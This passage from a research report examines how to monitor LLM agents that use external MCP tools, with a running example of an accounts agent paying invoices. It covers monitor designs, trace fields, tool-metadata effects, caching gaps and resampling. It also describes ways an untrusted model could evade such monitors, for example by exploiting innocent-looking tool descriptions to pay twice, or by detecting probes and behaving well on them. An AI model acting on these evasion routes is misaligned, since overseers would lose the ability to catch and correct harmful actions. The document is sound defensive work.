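The last column gives a rough minimum for d, because d is the largest difference any monitor with the same view could achieve. Adding the recipient's history raised this minimum from about 0.35 to 0.46, but the miss rate and the false alarm rate still add up to 54%.

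The estimate for benign runs, where the number flagged fell from 11 to 6, is weak because there were only 25 runs. In a larger set of 700 benign banking runs from several models, adding the history removed 75 flags. It could not have added any, because the second rule fires only when the first one does. A more informative measure is how much the change reduces detection.

The monitor let through about 50 of the 576 successful attacks because the recipient had already appeared in the account data. A monitor therefore needs to see more than the recipient's history. A payment to a familiar supplier can still be for the wrong amount, or for a bill the company has already paid.

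For emails in AgentDojo's office tasks, a similar rule flagged messages only if the recipient did not appear in earlier directory data. The false positive rate fell from 15.2% to 10.9%, but the detection rate also fell, from 42.5% to 39.2%, so the gap between them grew by only one percentage point. Knowing the recipient's history helped much less here than with payments.

A monitor should trust a value's provenance only if it can tie the value to a lookup that the agent really made.

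Kekatos and colleagues couldn't test the last two views because none of the 1,545 runs in that part of the study recorded an approval or a time. Approvals might separate harmful from harmless payments much better than the recipient's history does, but these runs provide no evidence either way.

### Twelve fields for each event

To make such tests possible, Kekatos and colleagues propose that traces record twelve fields for each event. The right-hand column gives examples for the accounts agent.

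| Fields | What they record | What the company could check |
|---|---|---|
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | Who acted, with which tool, and what they did | Whether the agent made a payment |
| `object`, `recipient` | What the action affects and who receives it | Which invoice the agent paid, and to whom |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | Where information came from and how far to trust that place | Whether an account number came from the company's own records |
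| `approval_id` | The approval that covers the action | Whether a person approved this payment |
| `timestamp`, `session_id` | When the event happened and in which session | Whether the approval is less than a day old |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | The relevant state before and after the action | Whether the agent has just changed the supplier's bank details |

The last pair would help with the combination of `edit_supplier` and `send_money`, because the changed bank details appear in the state between the two calls.

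The three collections record tools and actions, and some of their runs identify the object or recipient. None of them records real times or structured states. Explicit approvals appear in no AgentDojo runs, 1.2% of STAC chains and 0.4% of R-Judge records. Kekatos and colleagues argue that the missing fields take little work to add because the software that runs a test has all of them when the agent calls a tool. That software is less likely to have them when the tool is external, since the relevant state may be on the supplier's computers. The company might learn that the invoice server accepted a call without learning which account it paid.

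An approval field is also useful only if someone can approve actions during the run. In AgentDojo, the agent gets one user message at the start and then works alone, so no user can respond to a proposed action. Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks whose policies require the agent to ask before changing anything. In 52.5% of the 1,980 τ-bench runs, the user gave explicit permission before a change. The accounts agent would also have to stop and ask before paying, or `approval_id` would stay empty.

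If the history includes timestamps, a rule can require recent consent. In an example that Kekatos and colleagues wrote, MonPoly allowed the agent to send data out 12 hours after consent but flagged the same action after 48 hours. The example shows that the monitor can apply the rule, but not how much harm the rule would prevent.

### When more context makes a monitor worse

Some monitors do worse when they are given more of the trace to read. Pramod and colleagues compared several monitor designs on about 6,200 agent transcripts. The monitors were language models that scored suspicion from 1 to 10. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful request into parts that look innocent. In others, a tool result contains a planted instruction, which the agent either follows or ignores.

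The table shows the AUC for three designs that all used Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split requests | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
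| The whole conversation so far | The intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |

For split requests, the longer view helped whether the monitor was asked about the intent of the tasks or about the agent's action. For planted instructions, the longer view gave the best result of the three when the question was about the agent's action. When the question was about the intent of the tasks, the monitor's performance fell to little better than guessing, and it couldn't flag anything without also flagging at least 63% of harmless transcripts.

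The difference arises because the harmless transcripts also contain planted instructions, which the agent ignores. A monitor that looks for malicious content finds it in both groups. The groups differ in how the agent responds, and the third design's high score shows that the conversation contains enough information to tell them apart, so a lack of information can't explain the low score. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the second design also scored messages from users and tools while the third scored only the agent's.

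The same pattern appeared with other models. Nine models ran all three designs, and eight of them scored higher on planted instructions with the third design than with the first. The exception was the smallest, Qwen3.5 2B, which scored 0.814 with the whole conversation and 0.848 with only the current message. More context can therefore hurt a weak monitor even when the question is good.

Pramod and colleagues also tested transcripts in which the agent refused the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the tasks' intent often gave the refusal itself a score above 8 out of 10, apparently because it mentioned the harm. Monitors that judged the agent's action almost never flagged the refusal, but most still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts because of earlier steps. Pramod and colleagues also examined 21 early flags on harmful transcripts and found that 18 concerned preparation, such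 as drafting a deceptive message but not yet sending it. Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on how early the overseer wants to intervene.

These results are limited evidence about untrusted models. One model wrote the agents' messages and simulated most of the tool results, so the transcripts may be more uniform than real ones. The harm starts with a user or a planted instruction rather than with the model, and Pramod and colleagues caution that good scores are not evidence of robustness against an intentional adversary.

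Training can cause the same confusion between content and action. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate unsafe runs from all others. The probe perfectly distinguished runs that contained planted text from clean runs, even when the agent had behaved safely. Among runs with planted text, however, its AUC for predicting whether the agent would act on the text was only 0.672.

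Sinha then trained probes only on runs with planted text, so they could not succeed just by detecting that text. The same kind of probe reached 0.763 and another kind reached 0.853. A classifier that read only the visible text reached 0.855, so access to the model's internal activity gave no advantage in this test. Probes trained this way reached 0.896 and 0.912 on two other models. The original training method gave less consistent results on those two models. On one, the probe tended to score clean runs as more suspicious than safe runs with planted text. On the other, it detected both the planted text and whether the agent would act on it.

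A monitor can also read the whole conversation but score only the relevant parts. Pramod and colleagues tested another design in which one call to a language model picks out quotations that bear on the agent's behaviour, and a second call, given only those quotations and the original task, scores them. This design reached an AUC of 0.953 on split requests and 0.990 on planted instructions. For the accounts agent, the first call could pick out the supplier's past payments and the email with the account number, and the second could assess whether they justify the payment.

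## Why a monitor needs the tool metadata the agent read

The supplier's past payments and the email can help a monitor judge a payment, but the agent also read descriptions of its tools before it acted. None of the twelve fields that Kekatos and colleagues propose holds those descriptions. A monitor given a trace with all twelve would see that the agent called `settle_invoice`, but not what the agent had read about that tool or the ones it didn't call.

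The argument for giving the monitor this text has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tool metadata changes what an agent does.
2. Whether a call was a reasonable response to the task depends on what the agent had read.
3. A server can give out different metadata at different times and to different credentials.
4. A monitor that judges an agent's behaviour therefore needs the exact text the agent received, for every tool on its list, including the tools it did not call.

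A monitor needs the tool metadata if it scores how suspicious the agent's behaviour is, but not if it only checks the effects of actions. For example, if the company refuses every payment to an account outside its own records, the check needs only the account number, and the invoice firm's wording makes no difference.

### How wording changes an agent's choices

*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tests which tool a model calls when several do the same job. Public tools give agents many such choices. The paper found 78 different sets of parameters among 169 public tools named `send_email`. Those tools also differ in other ways, so comparing them directly wouldn't show which difference mattered. Li, Qiao and Gao instead built versions that differed in only one field: the server name, the tool name, the description or the parameter schema.

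The experiment covered five models and five tasks, such as sending an email, looking up the weather and placing an order. Each task had 50 requests, and each request came with two, three or five tools to choose from. Every version appeared equally often in each position in the list.

In one comparison, two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient parameter. When one tool called it `to` and the other `recipient_id`, the models chose the `recipient_id` tool in 1% to 10% of trials, depending on the model. When `receiver` replaced `recipient_id`, they chose that tool in 35% to 51% of trials. The requests never contained the word "receiver", so word matching alone doesn't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that `recipient_id` suggests an internal identifier, while the requests gave email addresses. When both tools included the same explanation of the parameter, the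 models chose the `recipient_id` tool in 40% to 50% of trials.

The order of the list also affects the choice. To separate this from the effect of the wording, Li, Qiao and Gao fitted a conditional logit model, which gives each tool a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of choosing the tool at position i is

Pr(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ).

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool has one version of the field and 0 if it has the other. The coefficient β measures how strongly the model prefers the first version, and γᵢ measures the advantage of position i over the last position. Suppose there are two tools, one with each version, and β = 2 and γ₁ = 1. The model chooses the tool with the preferred version 95% of the time when it is listed first and 73% of the time when it is listed second. If β = 0, the wording has no effect, but the model chooses whichever tool is listed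 first 73% of the time.

For email with three tools, the schema coefficient for GPT-5.4 mini was 4.13. This means that, with position held equal, the model was about 62 times as likely to choose a tool with the more common parameter names as one with the rarer names. The next table summarises the three-tool results across all models and tasks.

| Field that differed | Estimates with a 95% interval that excludes zero | Direction of those estimates |
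|---|---|---|
| Parameter schema | 23 of 28 | 22 favoured the commoner form |
| Description | 21 of 30 | All favoured the fuller description |
| Server name | 19 of 29 | 17 favoured the commoner name |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 | All favoured the commoner name |

Position mattered most when the tools were nearly identical. When two tools for placing a purchase order differed only in server name or tool name, all five models chose the first one listed in 92% to 100% of trials. A monitor therefore needs the text of the tool list in the same sequence the agent read it.

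A tool's suitability for the task can outweigh its position. When a request required sending a copy to a second person and only one tool had a field for this, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it came second. But when the same tool also used `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials, even though the other tool couldn't send the copy.

The wording of tool descriptions also affects how much work an agent does. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to fill gaps in tool descriptions and then ran agents on realistic tasks. The median success rate rose by 5.85 percentage points, but the median number of steps rose by 67%, and performance fell in about a sixth of cases. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested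 older models, found that edited descriptions could make GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use a tool more than ten times as often.

Together these experiments are strong evidence that metadata changes which tools agents use, but weaker evidence about harm. Li, Qiao and Gao used single requests, never executed the tools, and switched the models' reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. Choosing any of their tools would usually have been harmless.

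### What counts as a reasonable response

Hasan and colleagues give an example of a tool that looks up share prices. Its description mentions a start and an end but doesn't name those parameters or give a date format. When a user asks about one month, the agent requests several years of prices. A second version of the tool names both parameters and their format, and the agent requests only the dates it needs. A monitor that saw only the first request might suspect the agent of collecting more data than the task required. If the monitor also saw the tool's description, it could recognize that the agent may not have known how to specify the dates.

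The same problem can arise with payments. Suppose the accounts agent calls `settle_invoice(invoice_id="8841")`, receives the status "pending", and makes the same call again a minute later. The invoice firm might have described the tool in either of these ways:

| Version | Description | What the second call suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Settles an invoice. If the status is pending, call again to confirm." | The agent followed the instructions |
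| B | "Settles an invoice. Call only once per invoice." | The agent ignored a warning and may have paid twice |

The calls and results are the same in both cases, so a monitor that receives only those can't adequately judge the agent's behaviour.

The company could lose the same amount of money in either version, and it should stop the second payment if it can. Afterwards, with version A, it should find out whether the invoice server really needs a second call, while version B gives it a reason to audit the model's other runs.

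Metadata can show that a call has an innocent explanation, but it can't prove that the model was honest. An untrusted model could exploit version A to pay twice deliberately, and its calls would look the same as those of a model trying to help. An innocent explanation is therefore a reason to lower the monitor's suspicion, but not to remove it.

### The tools the agent did not call

A tool description's effect on an agent's choice depends on the descriptions of the other tools. Li, Qiao and Gao gave Gemini 3.5 Flash three email tools and varied how many had a fuller description. The model preferred the tool with the fuller description when only one had it (coefficient 3.50), but preferred the tool with the brief description when the other two had the fuller one (coefficient −1.83). A monitor that received only the chosen tool's description couldn't explain this reversal.

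One tool's description can also give instructions about another. Suppose the description of `check_invoice` includes the sentence "Pay overseas suppliers with `settle_invoice`, not `send_money`." The agent might follow this advice without ever calling `check_invoice`. If the monitor saw only the definitions of the tools the agent called, it would have no explanation for the switch from `send_money`.

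The full list also shows what else the agent could have done. Deleting a duplicate supplier record may be reasonable if the only alternative is to leave it in place. It looks worse if the list included a tool for archiving records, because the agent chose the option that is harder to reverse.

### How the monitor and the agent can read different text

A monitor can't reliably recover the tool metadata the agent read by asking the server for it later, because the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol lets a server change its list of tools over time. Under the standard, a server that offers change notices should send them to subscribed clients but isn't strictly required to. Clients that haven't subscribed receive no notice.

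The revision also lets clients keep a copy of the list. Each list comes with `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat its copy as fresh. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) specification defines this number as a hint, and the server may change the list before the time runs out. Clients don't have to follow the hint either, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* guide for developers.

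Suppose the invoice server sets `ttlMs` to 300,000 (five minutes), and the company's host hasn't subscribed to notices. The versions are those of the `settle_invoice` description above.

| Time | Event | Agent's copy | Server's current text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The host fetches the list | A | A |
| 09:02 | The invoice firm rewrites the description | A | B |
| 09:04 | The agent reads its copy and calls `settle_invoice` twice | A | B |
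| 09:10 | The monitor fetches the list and judges the run | A | B |

The agent followed version A, but the monitor reads version B and concludes that the agent ignored a warning. Neither the host nor the server has broken the standard. If the firm had instead replaced B with A, the monitor would have found a justification in A for a call that the agent had been told not to make.

Fetching the list sooner wouldn't solve this, because a monitor that fetched it at 09:04, just before the call, would also have read version B. The five-minute lifetime doesn't limit how old the agent's copy can be either. After 09:05 the host should fetch the list again when it needs it, but the standard allows the host to keep using the old copy if that request fails.

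A server can send a long list in pages. The client can store each page separately, with its own lifetime, and the standard doesn't guarantee that the pages are consistent with each other. An agent might read the first page from before a change and the second from after it. The server may never have offered that combination at one time, so even a complete history of the supplier's versions might not show what the agent read.

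The text can also depend on who requests it, because a server may return different tools to callers with different permissions. If the monitor uses a read-only credential, its list may omit `settle_invoice`. The company could share the agent's credential with the monitor, but then the monitor would be able to pay invoices, and it could still fetch the list at the wrong time. Lists may also vary between connections if the server follows a version of the Model Context Protocol older than the July 2026 revision, which stopped this variation.

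The company can avoid all these problems by recording the exact text the host sends to the model. A log of messages from the server isn't always enough, because the host may change them. For example, hosts commonly join the server's name and the tool's name into one, so the model reads a name that the server never sent.

*Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (Patodiya, 2026) tested whether tool results change between the network and the model. It passed 18 constructed results through four frameworks for building agents and checked whether each preserved the information a later program might need. It found 13 distinct failures, including structured values that survived only as text. Google's framework passed all the main checks. The tests didn't cover tool definitions, but they show that a valid message can change before it reaches the model.

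The record must also identify each tool reliably. The standard doesn't guarantee that server names are unique, so two suppliers could both offer a tool called `search` on a server called `files`. The host can record which connection each definition came through alongside the definition's text.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

An exact record shows what the agent read about a tool, but not whether that information was true. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Their program collected each tool's main function and the functions it relied on, up to three calls deep. A language model then judged whether the description matched the code, and found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%).

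Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description, so they could not be checked for mismatches. The program flagged mismatches in 11.2% of the other 17,030. The researchers then checked 200 flagged tools and 200 cleared tools by hand. They found that 8 of the flagged tools were consistent and 5 of the cleared tools had mismatches. If these error rates hold for the whole collection, about 13% of the described tools have mismatches. This estimate depends heavily on the five missed cases, and anything from about 11% to 16% is plausible.

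The most common fault, found in 35% of the mismatched tools, was a description that included features missing from the code. This may only make a task fail, but it is dangerous if the missing feature is a safeguard. One tool was described as asking for the user's approval before submitting an order to an exchange, but its code submitted the order directly. In about a quarter of cases, the main problem was that the code did something the description didn't mention. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service.

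About 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, although 35% of servers had at least one. Finding one mismatch is therefore a good reason to check the supplier's other tools.

In a larger study, *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 10,240 servers and found substantial mismatches in about 13%, a similar figure. But they compared each server's code with its general documentation, such as the README file, rather than with the descriptions that agents read. They also ignored features that were documented but missing from the code, the most common fault in the other study. Their results are more useful for judging whether a person choosing a server would know what it can do. For example, the documentation of one trading server didn't mention its functions for submitting and cancelling orders.

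Popularity was a poor guide to whether a server matched its documentation. Of the servers with fewer than 10 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, 53% matched fully, compared with 29% of those with 1,000 to 9,999 stars. The worst mismatches were rarer in the more popular group (2.3% versus 3.5%), and none of the 19 most popular servers had one.

The monitor can therefore use a tool's description as evidence about the agent's behaviour, but the description is a much less reliable guide to the tool's effects. The same is true of any risk labels the supplier attaches. Under the standard, clients are not to trust these labels unless they trust the server.

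### Poor descriptions are normal

A monitor that reads tool descriptions will find many bad ones, and it shouldn't treat them as signs of an attack. Hasan and colleagues examined 856 tools from 103 servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. In 56%, the tool's purpose was unclear. Descriptions also commonly omitted the tool's limitations or left parameters unexplained. These problems affected both company-maintained and volunteer-maintained servers. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that server descriptions lack the well-established standards of ordinary software documentation.

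A defect this common is almost no evidence of malicious intent. Suppose one tool in 1,000 comes from a malicious supplier, and all of those tools have defective descriptions, as do 97.1% of other tools. Finding a defect then raises the probability of malicious intent from 0.100% to 0.103%. An unclear purpose is slightly stronger evidence because it is less common among ordinary tools, but it would raise the probability only to about 0.18%. A monitor that flagged either defect would use up the audit budget on ordinary tools.

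Poor descriptions also make the model harder to judge. An agent that misuses a tool whose purpose is unclear may have made an honest mistake, so an untrusted model would have plausible excuses for many harmful calls. The company can reduce this problem by rewriting the descriptions of high-stakes tools and having the host send the model those versions instead of the originals. The company should probably test them first, since Hasan and colleagues found that fuller descriptions sometimes made agents perform worse.

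### Is the text too long?

One objection to giving the monitor all this text is its length. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that the text takes up more of the model's input as the number of tools grows. Developers quoted in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) report prompts of about 11,700 tokens (the word fragments that models read), 40% of them tool instructions. If the accounts agent's tool text were that long, a monitor that read it once in each of the agent's 10,000 daily runs would process about 47 million extra tokens a day.

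Storing the text is much cheaper than having a monitor read it. The host can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly change if the text does, and save the full text only when the hash is new:

```python
def record_tools(text):      # exactly what the host sends to the model
    h = sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
    if h not in saved_texts:
        saved_texts[h] = text
    return h                 # goes into the trace
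```

If the tools stay the same all day, 10,000 runs need one copy of the text and 10,000 32-byte hashes, which take up about 320 kilobytes. The company needs the saved text because nobody can reconstruct a description from its hash. Ordinary logging may not keep that text. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* conventions, a widely used format for such logs, include a field for tool definitions but advise against filling in its optional parts by default, because the field can be large.

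A separate hash for each tool is also useful. If a server returns the same tools in a different order, the hash of the whole list changes but the individual hashes don't. The company can then see that no wording has changed, and keep a record of the new order in case the order affected the agent's choice.

To save reading time, the monitor can compare the tool metadata with a version that the company has approved. If the hashes match, it can use a reviewer's notes on the approved text; otherwise, it can start with the changed lines. (Content binding goes further and cancels the approval whenever the text changes.) The monitor can't safely skip small changes, because replacing `to` with `recipient_id` was enough to make models abandon a tool almost entirely. A summary that left out the parameter names could fail for the same reason. For suspicious runs, the monitor should still be able to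 read the whole tool list, since a change to one description can alter the effect of the others.

Tool lists may become shorter. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers are working on a way for servers to start with a few tools and reveal more as the conversation goes on. The agent's list could then change several times within a run, so the host would have to record a hash of the list each time it calls the model instead of only at the start.

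### Could the text mislead the monitor too?

A more serious objection is that a description that misleads the agent could also mislead a monitor built on a similar model. The company can reduce this risk by putting the descriptions in a field marked as data, separate from the monitor's instructions, and asking the monitor whether the agent's action was a reasonable response to them. Pramod and colleagues' results support asking about the action, but their planted instructions were in tool results, so the benefit may be different for descriptions. The monitor might also still follow what it reads in the marked field.

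Judgments can be unreliable even when the descriptions are honest. Shi and colleagues asked the same language model two questions about the 400 tools they had checked by hand. When asked whether the description and code were consistent, the model found only 47% of the mismatches. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it found all of them, but 21% of its warnings were wrong. Asking both questions and having the model settle any disagreement in a third step worked best, finding 97% of the mismatches with 4% of warnings wrong.

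The 97% figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because half of the 400 tools came from those the program had already flagged. The program had cleared far more tools than it flagged, and if we account for the mismatches it missed among them, it would find about 83% of all mismatches. The method also needs the tool's code, which the company may not have.

Checks that don't use a language model are harder to mislead with words. A program can compare hashes, look for new parameters in a schema, or search past payments for an account number, and the wording of a description won't change the result. But such checks are poor at judging meaning. Shi and colleagues ran two conventional code security scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on the 197 tools with confirmed mismatches. Semgrep flagged 5 and Bandit flagged 34. Neither scanner was designed to find mismatches, so the test shows only that existing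 scanners can't replace reading the description.

The company can use both kinds of check if it limits which actions the supplier's text can justify. If a tool description includes "payments under £5,000 need no approval", that may explain why the agent didn't ask for approval, but it shouldn't override the company's own approval rule. A fixed check can apply that rule using the company's records.

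For the remaining judgments, the monitor could score a run with and without the metadata. If the score is much lower with the metadata, the monitor is relying on the supplier's text to excuse the agent, and a person can check whether the excuse is good. To save money, the company might add the metadata only for runs that look suspicious without it. But this would miss some harmful calls that look routine until the monitor reads the description. For example, a call to `add_note` seems harmless unless the description says the supplier receives a copy of every note. So the company would also need to check some low-scoring runs with the metadata.

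## What resampling shows when the tools are supplied from outside

Resampling adds evidence about what else the agent might have proposed. Just before sending a call, the host has the model write the same step several more times from the same input. Let c be that input, which includes the task, the trace so far and the tool list, and let p(a | c) be the probability that the model proposes action a given c. If the drafts are independent, the share that propose a estimates p(a | c).

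Suppose the accounts agent is about to pay account 71904425, but nine more drafts all pay account 60218837. The proposed payment is unusual for this model in this situation, so the company can hold it for a person to review or send one of the other drafts instead. If the model proposes a harmful payment with probability h, all n drafts are harmful with probability hⁿ. For ten drafts, that probability is about one in ten million when h = 0.2, but it is 1 when h = 1.

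External tools cast doubt on three assumptions behind resampling: that the protocol can tell whether two drafts propose the same action, that differences between drafts help identify the harmful ones, and that the host can collect drafts without executing them.

### When two calls are the same action

Take this draft as the starting point:

```
send_money(account="60218837", amount=4200, reference="March")
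```

The table compares it with three others. The "shared arguments" column shows how many of the distinct name-and-value pairs in the two drafts appear in both.

| Other draft | Same text | Same tool | Shared arguments | Same recipient and amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_money(account="71904425", amount=4200, reference="March")` | No | Yes | 2 of 4 | No |
| `send_money(account="60218837", amount=4200, reference="March bill")` | No | Yes | 2 of 4 | Yes |
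| `settle_invoice(invoice_id="8841")` | No | No | 0 of 4 | Depends on the invoice |

Comparing resampled tool calls as text counts a reworded payment reference as a disagreement, while comparing only the tool names counts a payment to the wrong account as an agreement. Counting the arguments that match doesn't help, because a wrong account lowers the score by the same amount as a reworded reference.

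The company needs to compare the calls' effects. In the notation used earlier, calls a and b have equal effects in state w if eₜ(a, w) = eₜ(b, w). Even this test is too strict, because the reference appears on the supplier's bank statement and is therefore one of the effects. The company has to decide which effects matter, which here are the recipient and the amount. It can read both from a call to `send_money`, but it needs the invoice firm's records to tell whether the third draft agrees with the original.

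*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents' tool choices, arguments and final messages vary when they repeat a task. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. To compare the tools used in two runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. This similarity averaged 0.87. Argument agreement, calculated like the shared arguments in the table, averaged 0.69, with 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for clear ones. The agents' final messages matched exactly less than 5% of the time.

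Most of the variation in arguments seems to have been harmless. The success rate was 90.2% on tasks where a model used similar tool sequences and 61.2% on the rest, while argument agreement had no detectable relation to success. That is plausible for ordinary work, where a search for "alice" finds the same contact as a search for "Alice". But it gives little reassurance about payments, where one argument determines who gets the money.

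Comparing tool names can miss a change in an action's effect. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded runs just before an important action, had a model generate that action again, and compared its immediate effect with the original's. In 23 of 78 combinations of model and action, the task still counted as a success although the effect had changed. In 22 of those 23, the model had called the intended tool.

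Yagubyan tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with a fixed set of ten tools. Newer models' results still vary between attempts at hard tasks. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), where agents work out a circuit's design by experimenting on its pins, two attempts at the same task differed by an average of 15.4 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 16.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 passed every claim in every repeat of a narrower task, checking 25 claims against technical datasheets. The company therefore has to measure variation on its own tasks, and it may find almost none on routine ones.

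Choosing how many fields to compare also involves a trade-off, because comparing more fields reduces misses but increases false alarms. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studied assistants that serve several customers and may reveal one customer's data to another. Monitors received two answers to the same request, generated with different versions of the other customer's data. Monitors that compared only the requested detail, such as a delivery address, caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. They flagged 0.9% of clean pairs. Monitors told to flag any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean pairs.

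Xu derives the false alarm rate for a rule that flags any difference in a chosen set of fields. If field j varies harmlessly with probability qⱼ, independently of the others, the rate is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₘ).

If five fields each vary independently 10% of the time, the chance that at least one varies is 41%. The company can keep this rate down for `send_money` by ignoring the reference field. With a new external tool, it may not know which parameters it can safely ignore.

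### Why agreement can't reveal a misleading description

The drafts are independent only in that each is a separate draw from p(a | c). They all share c, which includes the supplier's descriptions and schemas, so if that text misleads the model, it does so in every draft.

Suppose a misleading schema leaves each draft with a 5% chance of choosing the right tool. Li, Qiao and Gao saw similar shares after renaming one parameter. If the model writes ten drafts, the chance that all ten choose the wrong tool is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance that most of them choose the right tool is about three in a million.

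More drafts make the estimate of p(a | c) more precise, but they don't shift it toward the right tool. If the model chooses the right tool 5% of the time, a hundred drafts will almost certainly include that tool at least once, but on average only five will choose it. A model that chooses correctly 95% of the time would also produce a 95-to-5 split, with the right tool in the majority, so the company can't tell from the counts alone which tool is right.

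Measures of variety have the same limitation. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) proposes tracking the entropy of an agent's choices, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of choices that went to option i. An even split between two tools has an entropy of 1 bit, and a nine-to-one split has 0.47 bits regardless of which tool the agent chose more often. Arigbabu cautions that low entropy can reflect focus or rigidity, and high entropy can reflect useful exploration or instability. A change in entropy is therefore a reason to read the trace, but isn't enough to judge it.

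Research on question answering confirms that a model's separate samples often share their mistakes. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had two sizes of the Qwen3 model answer each question eight times, with reasoning switched on and off, and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question were identical. On a set of hard science questions with four options each, the probability was 0.65 for the smaller model without reasoning and 0.77 with it. Random choices among the three wrong options would give 0.33. Reasoning raised the probability in all ten comparisons, although it also made the models wrong less often. The questions had fixed answers, so the results may not carry over to tool calls, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that reasons at length will make varied errors.

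Methods that look for disagreement also fail on errors of this kind. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites tests in which consistency-based detectors did worse than chance on errors that a model repeated every time.

The drafts also share the agent's earlier steps. If the agent looked up the wrong supplier in its second step, every draft of its sixth step starts from that mistake. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar problem within a single line of reasoning, where successive readings of a model's answer share most of their history and so go wrong together. The company could resample the whole run from the beginning, but the new run would still read the same tool metadata.

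### Changing the tool list between drafts

To find out whether the metadata is responsible, the company has to change it. The host can draw some drafts with the original tool list and others with an altered one, keeping the task and trace the same.

| Change to the list | What a shift in the drafts suggests |
|---|---|
| Put the tools in a different order | The choice depends on position |
| Replace the supplier's descriptions with neutral ones | The choice depends on the supplier's wording |
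| Remove one tool | That tool's presence affects how the agent uses the others |

The last change would reveal the problem in the example where the description of `check_invoice` contained an instruction to pay overseas suppliers with `settle_invoice`. Ten drafts written with the full tool list might all use `settle_invoice`. If ten drafts written without `check_invoice` in the list go back to `send_money`, then the presence of `check_invoice` was affecting how the agent paid, even though the agent never called it.

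In an audit of multiple-choice tests by Ding (2026), which Althoubi summarises, shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so part of the agreement among answers before shuffling came from the order of the options. Althoubi adds that the data came from students' own runs, with no record of the exact model versions.

The company needs more drafts to detect a smaller shift. If neutral wording raises the right tool's chance from 5% to 50%, a test with a 5% false alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting the change with about 15 drafts from each list. For a change from 50% to 60%, the same test would need about 390 from each. Xu proves that the number of drafts needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the difference between the two distributions, so halving the difference quadruples the number.

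*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment along these lines, with 20,400 trials of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in four coding programs. It concerns skills, which are files of instructions that a coding agent opens after reading their names and descriptions, much as it chooses a tool. Some trials repeat identical inputs to measure ordinary variation. Others change the level of detail in names and descriptions, add competing skills, or vary the number of skills on offer from 1 to 140. One comparison tests whether making a skill available leads the agent to do something the task didn't request, such as running the project's tests. Most conditions get ten trials for each model, program and type of task, so individual comparisons will detect only large shifts.

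A shift doesn't show which list led to the better choice. Suppose the invoice server really needs a second call when a payment is pending, and the supplier's description explains this. A neutral description that leaves it out would make the agent behave worse. The company can avoid this only if it knows which parts of the supplier's description are true.

Finding no shift is weak evidence too. Changing the tools doesn't remove a mistake that comes from the model's training, and an untrusted model may propose the same harmful payment whichever tools are listed. It may also detect that the list was altered. As Xu points out, a system that detects it is being probed can behave well on the probes, so the comparison covers only the drafts the model produced.

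### Rules about sets of runs

Schneider's monitors can't exactly enforce the rule "The supplier's wording must not change who gets paid", or the earlier rule about salaries. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) provides the theory for such rules. It describes a system by the set T of all the runs the system can produce. An ordinary rule is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system obeys it if every run in T is in P. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable sets of runs, and the system obeys it if T itself is in H.

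One of their examples is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all runs. A run with a three-second delay doesn't break the rule by itself, because the other runs may be fast enough to compensate.

For the accounts agent, the rule about wording could read

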